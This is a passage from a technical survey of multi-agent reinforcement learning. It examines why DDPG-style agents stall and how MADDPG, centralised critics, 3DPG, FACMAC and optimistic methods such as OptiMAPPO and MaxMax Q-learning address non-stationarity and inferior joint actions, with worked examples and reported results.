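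Across seven tasks with ten runs each, this method outperformed a single actor, random samples around one actor's choice, and a group of independently trained actors. In one test, Jain and colleagues trained an agent to optimal performance with three actors and then removed all but the first. Its performance dropped sharply although the critic was unchanged, so a good critic was not enough for a single actor to find the best actions.

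In their comparison, SAC did better than single-actor TD3 but worse than TD3 with several actors, so a stochastic policy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The extra actors slow each decision and help very little when the critic has a single peak.

### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data, can also leave an agent stuck. But the deadlock in 1D-toy would stop even a network that could still learn, because the gradients are zero. A common treatment for lost plasticity is to reset some or all of the network's weights and retrain from the buffer. Jain and colleagues tried this with TD3 on a task with many local optima, resetting either the last layer or all layers at three different intervals. None of these versions beat TD3 without resets.

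Resets can help in other settings. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three control tasks with noisy observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and they helped more as observation noise increased. Plasticity loss was worst early in training. In the most difficult noisy settings, however, failure came mainly from unstable bootstrapped value estimates.

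The amount of exploration may also matter. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of a PPO policy's random actions significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. Both 2026 studies used stochastic policies, so it is unclear how far their results apply to DDPG, whose actor is deterministic.

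## Other learners as a moving target, and the centralised critic

A DDPG agent that trains alone can fail through overestimation, deadlock or saturation. When other agents learn at the same time, it can also fail because its stored data are out of date, even if its critic fits those data perfectly. Lowe and colleagues designed multi-agent DDPG (MADDPG) to address this problem by giving each agent's critic the observations and actions of all agents during training.

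### Non-stationarity

Non-stationarity is the change in one agent's learning problem that comes from other agents changing their policies. Suppose all agents see the state s, and everyone except agent i follows deterministic policies, written μ₋ᵢ. For agent i, the probability of the next state is then

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = P(s′ | s, aᵢ, μ₋ᵢ(s)),

and its reward is rᵢ(s, aᵢ, μ₋ᵢ(s)). The rules of the game, P and rᵢ, stay fixed. But when the other agents update μ₋ᵢ, the same action in the same state can lead to a different next state and a different reward. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) expresses this in terms of returns: an agent's expected return can change even while its own policy and the game stay the same.

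In a game with one state and one step, agent 1 chooses a number a₁, agent 2 chooses a₂, and agent 1 receives −(a₁ − a₂)², so its best reply is to match agent 2. Agent 2 plays 0 for a long time and then switches to 1. If agent 1 plays 0 throughout, its reward drops from 0 to −1.

In independent DDPG, each agent runs its own DDPG and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Agent 1's critic therefore sees a₁ but not a₂. If half of its replay buffer comes from before the switch and half from after, the critic learns the average reward for each a₁:

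Q(a₁) = −½a₁² − ½(a₁ − 1)² = −(a₁ − 0.5)² − 0.25.

This peaks at 0.5, although the best reply is now 1. The slope at 1 is −1, so an actor already playing 1 would move away from the best reply.

The calculation assumes that agent 1 tried the same range of actions before and after the switch. If agent 1 had followed agent 2 closely, its data near a₁ = 0 would come from the first period and its data near a₁ = 1 from the second. The critic would then learn that both actions earn about 0, and the actor could settle on either.

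If the buffer holds a million transitions, then 500,000 steps after the switch half of them come from before it and half from after. If agent 2 keeps playing 1, the peak reaches 1 after another 500,000 steps, so freezing agent 2 fixes the problem, but slowly. If agent 2's action instead drifts upwards at a steady rate, the peak always lags behind the action by the distance the action moves in 500,000 steps.

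Non-stationarity is less harmful when agents don't train on old data. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) note in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that independent Q-learning often worked well in earlier studies, which did not use deep networks. Agents without a replay buffer can gradually track each other's policies, whereas agents with one keep training on obsolete experience.

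### Correcting stale data

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists centralised critics, models of the other agents and changes to experience replay as the established remedies. The simplest change to replay is to keep only recent transitions. In the matching game, keeping only the newer half of the buffer puts the peak at 1. But a short buffer loses much of the variety that makes replay useful.

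Foerster and colleagues proposed two ways to keep the old data. One multiplies each transition's squared error by an importance weight,

w = (probability of the others' recorded actions under their current policies) / (their probability when the agent recorded them).

If agent 2 never explores, every old transition in the matching game has weight 0 and every new one has weight 1, so the critic peaks at 1.

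Exploration makes the weights vary widely. If agent 2 adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to its action, a typical old action of 0 has a weight of about 0.000004, while a rare old action of 0.8 has one of about 1,800. With several other agents, the weight is a product of such ratios. Foerster and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which limits the variance but introduces bias.

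Their other method gives the value network an extra input, called a fingerprint, that indicates when the agent recorded a transition. They used the training iteration number and the exploration rate at that time. With this input, agent 1's critic could learn one curve that peaks at 0 for the early data and another that peaks at 1 for the recent data. The actor's update would then use the current fingerprint for every sample.

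Foerster and colleagues tested both methods in the computer game StarCraft, with teams of three or five soldiers and a separate Q-learning agent controlling each soldier. Plain replay beat no replay in every case, even though the replayed data were stale. For networks that saw only the current observation, fingerprints improved performance greatly and importance weights only slightly. Using both brought no further gain.

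The methods helped less when the networks had a memory of earlier observations. In the three-soldier game they did not help at all, because the network could already infer from teammates' random actions that the data came from early in training. These experiments used Q-learning, and Foerster and colleagues left the extension to actor-critic methods for future work.

### The MADDPG algorithm

In MADDPG, agent i's actor μᵢ takes only its own observation oᵢ as input. Its centralised critic Qᵢ takes the actions of all N agents and state information x, which in the simplest case is all the agents' observations. Because each critic estimates one agent's return, the agents can have different or even opposing rewards. Every actor and critic also has a target copy, so three agents need 12 networks. After training, the agents need only their actors.

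The agents store joint transitions (x, a₁, …, a_N, r₁, …, r_N, x′) in a replay buffer. The target for agent i's critic is

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′), with aₖ′ = μₖ′(oₖ′) for every agent k.

The gradient for its actor, whose parameters are θᵢ, is

dJᵢ/dθᵢ = E[ dμᵢ(oᵢ)/dθᵢ × ∂Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)/∂aᵢ ], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ).

The other agents' actions in this second formula come from the buffer. (The algorithm as Lowe and colleagues printed it computes the next actions from the current observations oₖ, apparently a slip, since the critic evaluates those actions in the next state.)

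Computing the critic's target requires the other agents' policies. If these are unavailable, an agent can learn approximations from the other agents' observed actions. Lowe and colleagues tried this on a communication task, and the agents succeeded as often as they did with the true policies, although some of the approximations were quite inaccurate.

The main argument for MADDPG is that the environment becomes stationary once the critic takes all the agents' actions as input. The probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) is the same whichever policies produced those actions. In the matching game, a centralised critic can learn Q(a₁, a₂) = −(a₁ − a₂)² from both halves of the buffer, because a transition with a₂ = 0 is still correct evidence about what happens when agent 2 plays 0.

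### What remains non-stationary

Knowing every agent's action makes the transitions stationary, but their values still change when the other agents' policies change. Suppose the agents play the matching game forever with γ = 0.9, and agent 1 always plays 0. A stored transition with a₁ = a₂ = 0 has a reward of 0, and its value is also 0 while agent 2 keeps playing 0. After agent 2 switches to 1, agent 1 receives a reward of −1 at every later step, so the value of the same transition falls to −9.

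In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) point out that this affects both kinds of critic, because both estimate the value of the current policies. They expect centralised critics to cope better because these receive teammates' actions as input, so those actions don't add noise to the critics' targets.

MADDPG can also adjust to the change without waiting for old transitions to leave the buffer, because it recomputes its targets from the agents' target policies. Lowe and colleagues used τ = 0.01 and updated the networks every 100 time steps, so a target policy moves halfway to a changed policy in about 6,900 steps. The critic's value estimates take longer to adjust because it learns them by bootstrapping. A DDPG agent that trains alone has the same kind of moving target whenever its own actor changes.

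The actor's update has a more serious problem. In the one-step matching game, the exact critic's slope with respect to a₁ is −2(a₁ − a₂). MADDPG takes a₂ from the buffer, where it is 0 in half of the samples and 1 in the other half, so the average slope is

½ × (−2a₁) + ½ × (−2(a₁ − 1)) = −2(a₁ − 0.5).

The actor therefore stops at 0.5, where independent DDPG also stops, even though the centralised critic has no error. The two results agree because the independent critic learned the average value, and the slope of that average equals the average of the centralised critic's slopes.

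If the update instead uses agent 2's current action, the slope is −2(a₁ − 1) for every sample and the actor moves to 1. Redder, Ramaswamy and Karl (2022) make this change in *3DPG*, their distributed version of DDPG. They argue that it is "not wholly true" that MADDPG removes non-stationarity, and that the buffer only smooths it out because changes in the other agents' behaviour take time to appear in the stored actions. The change needs no extra information, since MADDPG already uses the other agents' policies in the critic's targets.

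*Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) applied the same correction to all its versions of MADDPG, crediting it to Iqbal and Sha (2019). FACMAC, a later method for cooperative agents, also uses current policies in the actor's update.

Even recent buffered actions can mislead the actor, because they include exploration. Suppose agent 2's policy is to play 1, the top of its range, but a tenth of the time it picks a random number between 0 and 1. The average a₂ in the buffer is then 0.95, and MADDPG's actor settles there instead of at 1. Redder and colleagues note that this bias disappears in the long run if the agents stop exploring.

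Current policies have a drawback too, because they can change abruptly. If agent 2 keeps jumping between 0 and 1, an actor that always follows one jump behind loses 1 each time, while an actor that stays at 0.5 loses only 0.25.

Experiments by Redder and colleagues show both effects. They first trained agents to move close to a set of landmarks and found no significant difference between 3DPG and MADDPG. Stale actions may have done little harm in this task because the reward depended only on the agents' positions and not directly on their joint action. They then had two agents share three landmarks and reduced the reward when the agents faced different directions, so that each agent's best action depended on the other's. Over ten runs, 3DPG found better policies sooner, but its results varied more during training.

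### Cooperative experiments

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG on a communication task with a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but cannot move. The listener sees three coloured landmarks and hears the speaker's messages, but does not know which landmark is the target. Both receive a reward based on the listener's distance from the target. The table shows the results after 25,000 episodes, with ten runs per method. REINFORCE is a policy gradient method that uses sampled returns instead of a critic.

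| Method | Listener's mean distance from the target | Episodes in which it reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.133 | 84.0% |
| DDPG | 0.456 | 32.0% |
| DQN | 0.754 | 24.8% |
| TRPO | 1.573 | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | 2.071 | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE | 3.333 | 13.6% |

With DDPG, the speaker always sent the same message, and the listener ignored it and moved to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suggest the main cause is an inconsistent gradient, because the speaker gets a low reward for naming the right colour if the listener then moves the wrong way. In support of this, they found that traditional policy gradient methods could learn when the listener only had to name the colour in a single step.

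This experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from removing non-stationarity. Moving to the middle is reasonable for the listener when the speaker's messages carry no information, and the speaker gains nothing from better messages while the listener ignores them. The failure could therefore persist even if one of the agents stopped learning. MADDPG also gives the listener's critic the target's colour, which independent DDPG does not.

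MADDPG's advantage was smaller in cooperative navigation, where agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. With three agents, MADDPG averaged 0.209 collisions per episode and DDPG 0.375, a reduction of 44%. With six agents, they averaged 1.366 and 1.585, a reduction of 14%. Average distances from the landmarks were almost the same, at 3.345 for MADDPG and 3.350 for DDPG with six agents. Lowe and colleagues trained each method only three times on this task.

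### Overestimation in centralised critics

A centralised critic can overestimate values just as DDPG's critic does, because it still bootstraps and its actor still learns to favour actions that the critic overrates. Ackermann, Gabler and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, measured this on cooperative navigation by comparing the critics' estimates with the returns the agents then received, averaged over five runs.

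MADDPG overestimated on average, especially early in training. Not every run overestimated, but those that did ended with significantly worse policies. In these tests, the relative size of the error did not differ significantly with the number of agents.

Multi-agent TD3 (MATD3) applies TD3's three changes to MADDPG. Each agent has two centralised critics, and the target calculation adds noise to every agent's next action. MATD3's critics underestimated the values, but its agents achieved higher returns than MADDPG's.

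Across 20 runs per task, MATD3 learned cooperative navigation faster than MADDPG and reached a similar final score. On the communication task, MATD3's final score was significantly better. Ackermann and colleagues chose MATD3's settings from 18 combinations but kept MADDPG's original settings, which Lowe and colleagues had tuned for the same tasks.

Of TD3's other changes, updating the actor less often made results better and more consistent on cooperative tasks, but adding noise to the target actions brought no significant gain. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the other agents' changing policies already vary the target actions in a similar way.

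### Variance in the actor's updates

Lowe and colleagues also argued that ordinary policy gradients become less reliable as the number of agents grows, and that a centralised critic reduces their variance. In their Proposition 1, N agents each choose action 0 or 1. Agent i chooses 1 with probability θᵢ = 0.5, and all agents receive a reward of 1 if their actions match. They state that a gradient estimate from one sample points in the right direction with probability proportional to 0.5ᴺ.

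The proposition is wrong as printed. The expected reward is the probability that all agents choose 1 plus the probability that all choose 0. At θᵢ = 0.5, raising θᵢ increases the first probability by as much as it reduces the second, so the true gradient is zero and no direction is correct.

The proof in the paper's appendix uses a different reward, which the agents receive only if they all choose 1. The argument works with this reward. The true derivative for each agent is 0.5ᴺ⁻¹, and a single-sample estimate is nonzero only if every agent chooses 1, which has probability 0.5ᴺ. That probability is 1 in 8 for three agents and 1 in 1,024 for ten. The other samples give no update rather than a wrong one, so the difficulty is sparse reward.

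This result applies to stochastic policies with gradients estimated from sampled actions. With a deterministic gradient, if each agent's action were the probability θᵢ itself and the critic had learned the expected reward exactly, every agent's slope would be 0.5ᴺ⁻¹. For ten agents the slope would be only about 0.002, but it would always have the correct sign.

A centralised critic does not reduce the variance of the sampled gradient in this game. Its value for a joint action is the reward, so with three agents, an agent's gradient estimate is 2 in one sample out of eight and 0 otherwise. An exact decentralised critic, which takes only one agent's action as input, gives action 1 a value of 0.25, the probability that both teammates also choose 1. The resulting gradient estimate is 0.5 when the agent chooses 1, which is half the time, and 0 otherwise. Both estimates average 0.25, but the variance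 is 0.4375 with the centralised critic and 0.0625 with the decentralised one.

Lyu and colleagues proved both parts of this comparison for cooperative agents with stochastic policies. Once the critics have converged to the true values of the current policies, centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected gradient, but the gradient's variance is at least as large with a centralised critic. This is because a centralised critic passes the variation in teammates' actions on to the actor, whereas a decentralised critic has already averaged over it.

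In practice, the critics have not converged. In the three-agent game, a decentralised critic must learn the value 0.25 from rewards of 0 and 1, and the correct value changes whenever a teammate's policy does. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states that centralised critics learn more stably for this reason. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off, since a centralised critic gives less bias but more variance than decentralised ones.

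MADDPG's actors are deterministic, so these theorems do not apply to it directly, but a similar effect occurs. At a₁ = 0.5 in the matching game, buffered actions give slopes of −1 and +1, while the independent critic gives 0 every time. Replacing the buffered actions with those of the current policies removes this variation, because a deterministic policy produces only one action for each observation.

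A centralised critic's estimates still vary with what the other agents observe. Suppose an agent earns 1 if its action matches the result of a fair coin flip that only its partner can see, and −1 otherwise. A decentralised critic correctly values both actions at 0. A centralised critic takes the coin's result as input and returns 1 or −1, although the actor cannot use this information.

In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, mostly with 20 runs per method, the two kinds of critic performed similarly on most tasks. Where they differed, the centralised critic was usually less stable. In one game, two agents face two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. They can listen for noisy clues and earn the most if they open the treasure door together. With a centralised critic, the agents learned to skip listening and open an agreed door immediately. In another task, where agents had to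 catch a moving target together, the centralised critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 cells.

A critic that receives only the true state can fail at the tiger game for another reason. Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that the state already includes the tiger's location, so the critic's estimate does not rise when the agents learn more by listening. This makes the critic biased whenever the agents see only part of the state. Critics that receive both the state and the agents' past observations avoid this bias and often perform best.

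*TANDEM* (2026) combines local and centralised critics. Where the two agree, each policy learns from its local critic, and the centralised critic corrects the policy only where the local view is misleading.

### The costs of centralised training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach to cooperative multi-agent learning. MADDPG is no longer widely used, according to Amato, although many newer methods have adopted its centralised critic. Researchers are still extending MADDPG. For example, *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) adds action inference and importance sampling.

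One drawback of a centralised critic is that its input grows with the number of agents. Lowe and colleagues note that this growth is linear, depending on what x contains, but it can be faster if each agent observes all the others. In cooperative navigation, each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of N landmarks and N − 1 other agents, which makes 4N + 2 numbers. Each action adds two more, so a centralised critic receives N(4N + 4) inputs. That is 48 for three agents and 440 for ten, compared with 16 and 44 for an independent critic. Lowe and colleagues suggest limiting each critic to nearby agents, but did not test this.

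Centralised training also requires the agents to share their observations, actions and policies. This is easy in a simulator but harder for robots that learn over an unreliable network. 3DPG allows for such a network by letting agents train on whatever data and policies have reached them, even old ones.

Redder and colleagues tested this on their task with two agents and three landmarks. When only about 2% of attempts to use the communication channel succeeded, the agents still learned reasonable policies, though more slowly. The information they used was often more than 500 steps old. With success rates between 5% and 37%, they did about as well as agents with immediate access to everything, and sometimes better. Redder and colleagues suggest that slightly old policies may stabilise training as target networks do.

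They also proved that 3DPG converges to what they call a local Nash equilibrium, under assumptions that include shrinking learning rates and limits on how old the data can be. The agents' learned critics define this equilibrium, so it may not be an equilibrium of the actual game if they are wrong.

Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler (2025), in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, remove the need for agents to share observations and policies. Each agent stores its own observations and rewards, but it still needs to know every agent's actions. Its actor outputs an action for every agent, and the agent carries out only its own. When computing its critic's targets, it uses the other outputs as guesses about its teammates' actions.

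The agent trains these guesses to maximise its own estimated return, and nothing forces them to match what the teammates do. Suppose that in the matching game agent 1 starts with a₁ = 0 and a guess of 0.4 for agent 2. Gradient steps move the two numbers towards each other until both are 0.2. If agent 2 then plays 1, agent 1 receives −0.64, but the gradient for its actor remains zero. Bolliger and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn incompatible policies in this way.

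To reduce this risk, they also tried two versions in which agents share their critics' parameters over a network. One replaces each critic's parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. The other adds a penalty when a critic's parameters differ from its neighbours'.

MADDPG reached better final scores than all three decentralised methods on a version of cooperative navigation with two or three agents. With four or five agents, the final scores were about equal, but MADDPG took longer to reach them. With ten agents, MADDPG and the averaging version were unstable, while the other two methods remained stable. MADDPG was still improving when this experiment ended, but running it longer or repeating it would have required too much computation.

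Sharing critics worked no better than sharing nothing. The stable methods did not solve the larger tasks. When Bolliger and colleagues watched the trained agents, they saw effective policies only in groups of two or three.

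## Cooperation: settling on an inferior joint action

Agents that share one reward have no conflict of interest, but they can still learn an inferior joint action. One cause is relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer an inferior joint action because each agent's part in it does better on average when its partners' actions vary. Each agent evaluates its own actions while its partners are still exploring, and the best joint action may give a high reward only when every agent does its part.

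### The climbing game

The standard example is the climbing game, which *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Claus and Boutilier (1998). Agent 1 picks a row, agent 2 picks a column, and both receive the reward in that cell:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
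| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When its partner picks actions at random, agent 1 receives an average reward of −6.3 for A, −5.7 for B and 1.7 for C. Agent 2's average rewards for the same actions are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore drift towards C, where they receive 5. Agent 1 can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and agent 2 can raise it to 7 by following. They stay there because (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium, and the reward falls from 7 to −30 if either agent tries A alone.

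If agent 2 splits its other choices evenly between B and C, A is agent 1's best action only when agent 2 plays A more than 61% of the time. More data would not help, because the true average rewards favour C. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) presents a method that reduces sampling error and tests it on a version of the climbing game with changed rewards. With the original rewards, even the exact policy gradient initially points away from the optimum.

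Learners tend to settle on the joint action with a reward of 7. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), MADDPG averaged 170 over episodes of 25 steps, or 6.8 per step. Independent Q-learning averaged 195, or 7.8 per step, so some of its runs must have found the joint action with a reward of 11, but its standard deviation was 68.

In the related penalty game, the outcome depends on the penalty for a mismatch. Two opposite corners of a three-by-three table give a reward of 10, the other two corners give k, the centre gives 2 and the remaining cells give 0. Against a random partner, a corner action averages (10 + k)/3 and the middle action 2/3, so a corner action has the higher average only if k is above −8. MADDPG received 10 per step at k = 0 and only 2 per step at k = −25 and below.

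### A broad low hill and a narrow high one

Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, studied the problem with continuous actions. Their game has one state, two agents and one number per action. The reward is the larger of

f₁ = −0.8 [ ((a₁ + 5)/3)² + ((a₂ + 5)/3)² ] and

f₂ = 10 − (a₁ − 5)² − (a₂ − 5)².

The first is a broad hill that peaks at 0 when both agents play −5. The second is a narrow hill that peaks at 10 when both play 5. (The printed coefficients put both peaks at (5, −5), but the text places the low one at (−5, −5), so the high one presumably belongs at (5, 5).)

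DDPG's actors usually start with actions near 0. At (0, 0), f₁ is −4.4 and f₂ is −40, so the low hill determines the reward, with a slope of −0.89 in each action. Small gradient steps therefore take both agents to (−5, −5). If one agent then moves to 5 alone, the reward falls from 0 to −8.9. If actions range from −10 to 10, the low hill determines the reward for about 79% of joint actions.

In 50 runs, MADDPG never reached the higher peak, while Multiagent Soft Q-learning reached it in 72%. Each soft Q-learning agent learns a stochastic policy over joint actions and carries out only its own part of the sampled action. The probability density of a joint action is proportional to exp(Q/α). Rewards were divided by 10, so the two peaks differ by 1. With α = 1, the higher peak is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the lower one, and the agents sample widely. With α = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely.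 Wei and colleagues kept α at 1 for the first 100 of 150 training epochs, then lowered it to 0.001 over 15 epochs.

Wei and colleagues attribute MADDPG's failure to averaging the critic's slopes over partner actions from the replay buffer. But when a₁ is 0, the low hill lies above the high one for every possible a₂, so agent 1's slope never points towards the high hill. An actor that starts near 0 would therefore fail even without averaging.

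Their method also scales poorly, because each agent's policy must cover the actions of the whole team. They tested it only on this game.

### FACMAC

*FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) changed both MADDPG's critic and its actor update. FACMAC is for cooperative tasks, so all agents share one critic. This critic is factored. For each agent, a network computes a utility from that agent's own observations and action, so its input is small however large the team is. A mixing network then combines the utilities into one value, Q.

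In the main version the mixing is monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's utility never lowers Q. In the climbing game, agent 1 should prefer A to B if its partner plays A, and the reverse if its partner plays B. A monotonic critic cannot represent this, because agent 1's utilities rank its actions the same way whatever its partner does. Peng and colleagues therefore also tested a non-monotonic version.

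The new actor update, called the centralised policy gradient, replaces the buffered partner actions in MADDPG's update with actions from the partners' current policies, as 3DPG does.

A ridge-shaped reward shows why this can matter. Suppose two agents earn

r = (a₁ + a₂)/2 − 50(a₁ − a₂)²,

so that they gain by raising their actions together and lose heavily if they differ. Agent 1's slope is 0.5 − 100(a₁ − a₂). When both agents currently play 0, the centralised gradient gives each a slope of 0.5, and they climb together. With buffered actions that average m, agent 1 stops at m + 0.005 and has to wait for the buffer to catch up. With a full buffer of a million transitions, moving from 0 to 1 in this way would take about 100 million steps.

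Peng and colleagues describe the gradient as optimising over the whole joint action space, whereas MADDPG optimises each agent's action separately. This overstates the difference. For a smooth critic, the slope in any joint direction is a weighted sum of the agents' separate slopes, so the joint slope is zero whenever every agent's own slope is zero. The gain comes from evaluating those slopes at the actions the agents' current policies choose.

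### Gradient or critic?

The continuous matrix game of Peng and colleagues has a similar ridge. The reward rises along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and everywhere else a small penalty grows with distance from the origin. MADDPG got stuck in a local optimum within 200,000 steps, but it reliably reached the best joint action when it used the centralised gradient with its usual critic. FACMAC with its monotonic critic also got stuck, despite using the centralised gradient, while the version with a non-monotonic critic succeeded.

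The critic matters more in larger tasks. Peng and colleagues built Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a benchmark that divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents. FACMAC clearly outperformed MADDPG on all three tasks they tested, with seven runs each. They then tested the centralised gradient and the factored critic separately on a swimming robot. The centralised gradient made no difference with either critic when there were 2 agents, but with 10 agents it improved learning significantly when the critic was factored.

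The results were similar on a very hard battle in the game StarCraft II. MADDPG learned nothing useful with either gradient, while FACMAC did significantly better even with the old gradient and improved further with the new one. A Q-learning method with the same monotonic critic and no actor matched FACMAC on the continuous tasks, so the factored critic probably explains most of the advantage there.

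In a pursuit task where catching the prey with a partner nearby earns a reward of 10 and catching it alone incurs a penalty of 1, only the version without the monotonic constraint learned to catch the prey. On the harder StarCraft battles, however, that version did significantly worse than the monotonic one.

FACMAC's robot results also vary widely. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran it on nine Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks. Its average return was 308 on a four-legged robot controlled by two agents, and 5,379 on the running HalfCheetah controlled by three agents, with a standard deviation of 4,229 on HalfCheetah.

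### Three causes that look alike

A team may get stuck on an inferior joint action because each agent averages over its partners' varied actions, because the action is a local optimum of the joint reward, or because the agents lack the data they need to find a better one. All three can happen in the two-hill game.

Suppose both actors currently play 3, but 80% of agent 2's buffered actions are −5 and 20% are 3. Agent 1's slope is +4 when agent 2 plays 3 and −1.4 when it plays −5. Averaged over the buffer, the slope is about −0.3, which moves agent 1 back towards the low hill. FACMAC avoids this averaging over old actions by using only current actions in its gradient, so the slope is +4 and both agents climb to 10. This helps less when the current policies are themselves random, as at the start of the climbing game, because a partner's current action is then as varied as its old ones.

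Now suppose both actors play 0 and the critic is exact. FACMAC's gradient is −0.89 for each agent, and the team ends at (−5, −5) with a reward of 0. The joint gradient fails here even without averaging or critic error. The low peak is a local optimum, like those that trap a single agent. Even if the agents moved together in a straight line from it to the high peak, the reward would first fall to about −8.6. Escaping it requires searching distant joint actions, for example through the wide sampling of Multiagent Soft Q-learning.

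The third possibility is that the agents have never tried a joint action near (5, 5). The critic then hasn't learned that rewards are high there, so searching its estimates doesn't help. Independent exploration makes such gaps likely. If each agent explores at random 10% of the time and must land in a particular 5% of its range, two agents will both succeed on the same step once in 40,000 steps on average, and four agents once in 1.6 billion. The agents need to coordinate their exploration, for example by using a shared random signal.

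Better exploration does not solve the problem of averaging. Zhao and colleagues tested two general exploration methods on the climbing game, and both settled at a reward of 7 per step. The game has only nine joint actions, so agents that start by acting randomly soon try them all anyway.

### Optimistic updates

An agent that assumes its partners will learn can value each action by the reward it earns when they cooperate. Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning (2000) does this by never lowering a value estimate. In the climbing game, agent 1's actions then have the values 11, 7 and 5, and agent 2's have 11, 7 and 6, so both agents choose A.

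Hysteretic Q-learning (2007) is less extreme, because it uses a smaller learning rate to lower values than to raise them. When the smaller rate is one tenth of the larger and the partner acts randomly, agent 1's values settle around 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2. A still has the highest value, although its average reward is −6.3.

Combining optimism with bootstrapping can worsen the critic's overestimation. Zhao and colleagues trained a deep version of hysteretic Q-learning on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. In the two tasks they examined, the most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst performance.

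OptiMAPPO avoids settling on an inferior joint action by changing only the policy update of MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. MAPPO makes an action more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. OptiMAPPO leaves out the second adjustment. In the paper that introduced it, OptiMAPPO earned 11 per step in the climbing game, compared with 7 for MAPPO. It also earned 10 per step in every penalty game, while MAPPO earned 2 whenever the penalty was nonzero.

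On the two robot tasks where FACMAC scored 308 and 5,379, OptiMAPPO scored 6,104 and 6,888. This gap is poor evidence that optimism helps, because the two methods differ in almost everything else. A better test varied only the weight OptiMAPPO gave to bad outcomes, from none to the full weight MAPPO gives them. On HalfCheetah with six agents, results improved steadily as the weight fell. Discarding bad outcomes also discards data, and OptiMAPPO learned more slowly than its rivals early in training on the robot tasks.

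### MaxMax Q-learning

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought optimism to agents that resemble independent DDPG. In their method, MaxMax Q-learning, each agent learns which next states can follow from its own action:

1. Two networks predict the 5% and 95% quantiles of each coordinate of the next state.
2. The agent draws samples, usually 15, from between these bounds and adds the next state that actually occurred.
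3. For each candidate it adds the reward predicted by a learned model to the discounted value of the best next action.
4. It uses the highest of these sums as the critic's target.

If the candidates are worth 0, 2 and 9, the target is 9, whereas independent DDPG would learn something closer to their average. The method assumes a deterministic environment, so any variation in the next state must come from the partners. It also requires the partners' actions to affect the next state, because the reward model has no other information about them.

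Zhu and colleagues compared the method with independent DDPG and its hysteretic variant, using eight runs per task. In the central-target game, agents on a line earn the most if they all move into a narrow region in the middle, but they can also earn a smaller reward at the edges. In the joint-entry task, agents must enter a target area together and lose reward if only one enters. The table shows average returns.

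| Task | MaxMax Q-learning | Hysteretic DDPG | Independent DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central target, 2 agents | 19.6 | 19.5 | 14.7 |
| Central target, 5 agents | 20.4 | 16.0 | 13.9 |
| Joint entry, small penalty | −15.7 | −19.1 | −30.9 |
| Joint entry, large penalty | −18.0 | −50.1 | −60.3 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | −134.1 | −152.7 | −163.8 |

Simple hysteresis did nearly as well as MaxMax Q-learning when the penalty was small or there were only two agents on the line. Sampling possible next states helped most where failed attempts to cooperate were heavily penalized. With the usual rewards for cooperative navigation, which include no such penalty, MaxMax Q-learning learned slightly more slowly than both versions of DDPG and reached similar final performance.

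The method predicts each coordinate separately, so it may sample impossible states. If a partner can only be at (0, 0) or (1, 1), the bounds also allow (0, 1). Taking the maximum then favours impossible states that the critic overrates. Zhu and colleagues propose modelling the coordinates jointly in future work.

### Noisy rewards

Optimistic learners can attribute a high reward to cooperation when it was due to chance. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, and a gamble earns 20 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, whatever the partner does. The gamble earns 2 on average, but a learner that never lowers its estimates would value it at 20, and the hysteretic learner above would settle at about 10.5. Both would choose the gamble over the safe action. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave the study of random rewards to future work.

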